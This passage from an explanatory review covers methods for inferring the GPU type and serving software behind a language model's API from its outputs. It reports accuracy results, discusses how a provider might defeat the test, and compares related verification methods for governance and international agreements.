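Accuracy at temperature zero was also perfect for the engine and the attention code, and 113 prompts were enough to reach it. Identifying the engine took only about 10 prompts, while the attention code and the GPU type took close to 100. The most useful prompts differed between models, so a tester has to select them separately for each one. Llama-3.2 needed almost only yes-or-no questions, whereas Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, needed more of the long texts than the other models did.

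Above temperature zero, random sampling hides part of the signal. To compensate, the researchers asked each question 768 times per system for training and 50 times for testing. The table gives the accuracy of identifying the GPU type, where chance is 33%. The last column gives the accuracy at temperature zero when they trained on batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and tested on 256.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.6 | Temp. 0.9 | New batch size |
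|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 70% | 50% | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 98% | 77% | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 65% | 49% | 57% | 68% |
| Average | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 83% |

Wimbauer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from a new batch size marginal, which is fair for Qwen2.5-7B but not for Qwen3-4B, where the error rate for GPU type rose from zero to about a third. Their introduction gives an accuracy of 76–80% "in many configurations" at non-zero temperatures. This matches the averages for the inference engine, but the averages for GPU type are lower at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9.

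The tester also has to train at the temperature the provider uses. When the training and test temperatures differed, accuracy for the GPU type fell to between 34% and 42%, barely above chance. The tester should therefore set the temperature to zero where possible, but many newer models don't allow this. Anthropic's API returns an error for any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. In the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's customers report that its reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. Wimbauer and colleagues tested no temperature above 0.9.

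When the tester knew the system prompt, changing it had little effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 99.7% with prompts from real chatbot applications such as a travel guide and a writing tutor.

A more basic problem is that Wimbauer and colleagues' classifier, like HSPI-LD, cannot identify a component that is missing from its reference set. They removed one component at a time from the training data, for example every system with an A100, and tested only on systems that contained it. Identification of the engine suffered least.

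All three models ran in BF16, the format in which Yuan and colleagues found the largest differences between set-ups. The results therefore don't show how well the text-only method works in FP16, where even HSPI-LD, which has access to logits, was often less accurate.

The number of queries in a test depends heavily on temperature. At temperature zero, a test takes 113 short queries. At higher temperatures, repeating each query 50 times brings the total to 5,650, although accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20 repetitions. The reference data require about 2.6 million replies for each temperature, because each of the 113 prompts is asked 768 times on each of 30 systems.

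### One service uses several chip types

So far, the test has assumed that one kind of machine answers every query, but a provider might spread its traffic over whatever chips are available. DeepSeek's engineers, for instance, validated part of their serving software on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, though that does not show that a single DeepSeek service uses both.

The problem is most obvious with aggregators, companies that pass a customer's request to one of many providers. Bruckner's survey of one aggregator, OpenRouter, covered 165 models and 53 providers. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, their answers differed too much to count as a match under Bruckner's method. Differences that large probably come from changes to the model or its number format, but they show that one model name can cover several set-ups.

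Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wimbauer and colleagues tested a service that runs on a mix of chip types, and both methods combine several replies before classifying them. Each HSPI-LD sample contains four replies, so if half the traffic goes to A100s and half to H100s at random, only one sample in eight will come entirely from one chip type. The rest will match nothing in the reference set. The text-only method combines 113 or more replies, so practically every list of scores would mix the two chip types.

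A tester who suspects a mixed fleet should train the classifier on single responses, even if that lowers its accuracy. The tester can also repeat one query at temperature zero. If the log-probabilities fall into a few distinct groups, several configurations may be in use, although changes in batch size can produce the same pattern. On an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which names the provider with each reply, the tester can sort the replies by provider.

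Majority voting, which helps when one configuration produced all the samples, is misleading here. If 70% of the traffic went to H100s and 30% to A100s, the vote would name the H100 and hide the rest. The tester should estimate the shares instead. Suppose the classifier has to choose between two chip types and is right with probability a for each. If it labels a fraction s of the samples as A100, the true share p is approximately

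p = (s + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

If the classifier is 95% accurate and labels 32% of samples as A100, the true share is about 30%. As accuracy approaches 50%, this estimate becomes useless because calculating it means dividing by a number close to zero. The tester must also measure accuracy under conditions like those on the live service, because a figure from a lightly loaded rented server will usually be too high.

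## What a result proves, and its uses in governance

The test's output is the name of a configuration, such as an A100 running FlashAttention-2 in BF16. This result supports only the claim that the replies fit that configuration better than any other in the reference set. The claim applies only to the machine that answered the test queries, at the time it answered them.

Customers and governments often want to know more than a match can show. A match does not identify the individual card or its location. It does not show how many servers are in use, because the same replies could come from one server or a thousand. It also doesn't show which chips trained the model, because the rounding in the outputs comes from the chips that serve it.

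If the replies match a chip that has no protected mode for customers' data, the customer has important evidence that their data lacked that protection. A match to an H100, which has such a mode, doesn't show that the operator switched it on.

The classifier must name a member of its reference set even when the true chip is absent, so the tester may do better to check only whether the replies fit the advertised configuration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem, checking a data centre's declared work against the electric current its GPUs draw. It uses a one-class model trained only on recordings of the declared work, and sets the threshold for a mismatch using further recordings of the same work.

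An HSPI tester could train a one-class model on the advertised configuration, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this. A closed classifier can label an unlisted chip as the advertised one, which wrongly reassures the customer. With a one-class model, the most likely mistake would instead be wrongly accusing an honest provider because its library version is missing from the reference data.

### How many flags would be correct

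The probability that a flagged provider has made a false claim depends on both the test's accuracy and how common false claims are. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 1,000 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) each advertise a chip, and that 50 of them misstate it. Suppose also that the test is right 85% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
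|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| True claim | 142.5 | 807.5 | 950 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

About 43 flags are correct and 143 are false, so the chance that a flagged endpoint misstated its chip is only 23%. Of the endpoints that pass, 99% stated their chip correctly, compared with 95% of all endpoints.

A flag is much more likely to be correct if false claims are more common. In the audit of Llama services that Bruckner cites, 11 of 31 failed to match the published model. If providers misstated their chips that often, 76% of flags would be correct. But that audit tested models, and the rate for chips could be very different.

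Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. If the tester flags only endpoints that fail three separate tests, about 31 of the false claims and 3 of the true ones remain, so 91% of the flags are correct. Repetition does not remove a systematic error. Suppose 30 of the honest endpoints fail every time because they run a library version missing from the reference set. The tester then has about 31 correct flags and 33 false ones, and more tests will not clear those 30 endpoints. A better next step is to run the advertised chip with other software versions and see whether the flagged replies match any of them.

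### When a provider tries to defeat the test

A provider can add noise to hide the signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest random bit flips in the logits, which take little extra computing, or noise in the inputs, which may make the answers worse. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that noise strong enough to hide the signal in their yes-or-no questions would also flip some otherwise stable answers. They think most everyday uses could tolerate this, but medical decision support or safety-critical control might not. Neither paper reports an experiment on how much noise a provider would need.

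Noise hides the true chip but doesn't make the replies look like those from the advertised chip. A one-class model might therefore reject the noisy replies, whereas a closed classifier would still assign them to one of its known classes.

Wimbauer and colleagues argue that preventing identification is fundamentally hard because it would require eliminating the numerical differences between systems. Providers use different chips and software for good reasons, such as their budgets and the speed their customers need, so the whole industry is unlikely to adopt the same system. This is a good argument that the differences will persist, but they accept that a single provider could still hide them with noise.

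If a provider relays some requests to other hardware, the test can correctly identify the hardware that answered its queries, but the customer's ordinary work may run on different hardware. Zhang and colleagues also describe a middleman who resells another company's service and deceives both sides. Test queries that resemble the customer's normal traffic give a more representative result, but HSPI's requests for random words are easy to recognise.

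Software can also reproduce a chip's arithmetic. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts, to the last bit, a language model's intermediate values on an A100, H100, L40 or L40S, so matching values don't prove that a real chip produced them. But emulation is slow. Cankaya's estimates imply that redoing 3,200 requests to a large model would keep at least 30 server processors busy for a day. A company trying to save money on chips would gain nothing by emulating them, but a government with other motives might still do it.

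### Three possible users

Zhang and colleagues propose several uses in governance but do not test them. If HSPI worked perfectly, they write, users could produce and check a model's bill of materials, a list of the hardware and software components behind it. Auditors could trace a change in a model's behaviour to a change in the system that runs it. The industry could also agree on standards for documenting chips, library versions and compilers.

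HSPI could check some entries in a bill of materials, such as the number format and usually the GPU type, but not a CUDA version that leaves the results unchanged. It would work best where such a list exists, because the tester could use it to choose which configurations to include in the reference set. HSPI might therefore benefit more from documentation standards than it would contribute to establishing them.

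**A customer auditing a contract** can make the best use of HSPI. If the model is open, the customer can build a white-box reference set, and the contract can require the provider to name its software versions, return enough log-probabilities and accept queries at temperature zero. A mismatch would then justify asking for the provider's records, but would not prove a breach. The researchers tested HSPI on servers they had set up themselves, so it is an inference that the method would work in such an audit.

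Many customers care less about the chip than about whether the model runs as advertised. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a more direct test of that. Most inference engines choose a token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the largest total. If the provider and the tester share the seed that generates the random numbers, the tester can work out which token should have come out. The score for each token is

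d = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

where ℓ stands for the logits in the tester's copy, g for the random numbers and T for the temperature. The token v is the one the tester's copy picks, and c is the one the provider returned. The two are the same more than 98% of the time, which makes d zero, so the tester averages the score over many tokens. This method separated a model quantized to 4 bits from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

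DiFR treats differences between GPU types as harmless noise. Karvonen and colleagues set the normal range using honest runs on both A100s and H200s, so swapping one for the other should not be flagged. They had to choose which differences to allow. For one model, they left out the runs on Hugging Face's Transformers library because these deviated about as much as a change of number format did. At temperature zero the random terms vanish, so a customer can test an open model without the provider's help.

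**A regulator checking a public claim** has a harder task. Ríos and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly serves its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The weights are open, so a regulator could run the model, but would need an Ascend 950 to build the reference set. A foreign regulator may not be able to rent one. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wimbauer and colleagues tested a Huawei chip.

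Without an Ascend 950, the regulator could only compare DeepSeek's replies with those from other chips. A close match with an NVIDIA configuration would be evidence against the claim, at least for the queries in the test. If none matched, that would be weak evidence for the claim, because DeepSeek might be using an NVIDIA chip with software that the regulator had not tried. Ríos and colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but HSPI cannot check those reports.

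**Parties to an international agreement** would mostly need information that HSPI cannot provide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The parties would have to check that declared work is as described, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Outputs from a public API could help only with the first check, and only for the small part of the work that reaches the API. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the other side may be a well-resourced state, which could afford relays and emulation.

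Governance proposals rely on evidence other than hardware identification from a model's replies. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists human-led audits, software audit trails, hardware attestation and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would locate chips through inspections or signals from the chips.

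No regulator, standards body or treaty organisation is known to have adopted HSPI. Wimbauer and colleagues cite it as the work closest to their own, but their paper is about computer security. Ríos and colleagues, who write partly for policymakers, say that outputs can reveal the serving hardware but do not cite HSPI. Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion in a paper on governance, also without citing it. The regulatory and treaty uses described here are therefore inferences from what the method can do.

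### Methods that need the provider's help

A cooperative provider can supply much stronger evidence. The table compares HSPI and DiFR with four methods that require records from the provider or access to its chips.

| Method | What the provider must supply | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| HSPI | API access | The best-fitting chip type and software in the reference set |
| DiFR | A shared seed, or API access at temperature zero | Whether the model and its settings are as claimed |
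| Bit-exact re-computation | Detailed records of each computation | Whether the recorded computation produced the recorded result |
| Chip-class signature | Permission to run test code on the chip | The GPU type |
| Hardware attestation | A chip with a protected signing key | The identity and security state of a machine |
| Individual-GPU fingerprint | Earlier registration of the card, and permission to run test code | Which card ran the code |

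**Bit-exact re-computation** repeats a sample of the provider's work and compares the results to the last bit. Cankaya found that this needs five recorded facts:

1. The chip's product model.
2. The exact model weights, in the number format the provider uses.
3. The way the provider divides the work among chips.
4. The software versions, including any custom routines.
5. The batch size at each step.

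The provider can also store a short cryptographic digest of one late intermediate value, which depends on nearly all the computation before it. The verifier recomputes the value and checks its digest against the stored one. Unlike HSPI, this check gives a pass or fail result, and the provider cannot blame a mismatch on rounding noise.

The verifier needs to check only a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k samples is

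P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. This chance does not depend on how many records the provider holds, as long as there are many more records than samples.

Cankaya's method does not work with routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, and the emulator covers only NVIDIA chips. Batch-invariant kernels make HSPI easier, but their results don't depend on the batch size, so a provider could process unreported requests in the same batch without changing the recorded outputs. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results do depend on the batch size.

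Sampling also can't reveal work that never enters the records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, proposes collecting the evidence with network taps and having the provider commit to its records before the verifier chooses a sample. The design is meant to tie each pass through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran.

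**Chip-class signatures** use the same rounding differences as HSPI, but the verifier chooses the calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the GPU runs a fixed series of matrix calculations in several batch shapes. The pattern of rounding differences is then used as a key to scramble a large block of data in the GPU's memory. A different type of chip should produce a different key and fail the check, but another card of the same type would pass. Monfared and colleagues describe this as "not a secure binding". A software update could probably change the key too, because the rounding differences depend partly on NVIDIA's libraries.

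**Hardware attestation** uses a secret key held in the chip, rather than arithmetic. The chip signs a statement about its identity and state with this key. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains, an operator's ordinary logs come from the same software that is in doubt, so the evidence has to come from a level that the operator cannot rewrite. Attestation can therefore address the protected mode, which HSPI cannot. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Google, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent already sell a related service, virtual machines that shield their contents from the operator.

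Some forms of attestation still depend on the operator's honesty. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes how a customer can check a machine's serial number, but this helps only if the operator has correctly reported which machine should be doing the work. Someone with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its key. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its protected mode covers.

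**Fingerprints of individual GPUs** could identify a card without a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) make the processors within a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it reflects tiny manufacturing differences, so it can distinguish cards of the same type even though they do the same arithmetic. In a test with 24 H200s, a single run identified the right card 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. The method requires registering each card's fingerprints before the card is sold.

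Tee and Happel want to use the fingerprint to check a card's location. A server sends a challenge, and the time until the right answer arrives limits how far away the card can be. But the calculation takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. At the speed of light, that is enough to move the card more than 4,000 kilometres further away without delaying the answer. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same over a card's lifetime, after transport or at different temperatures.
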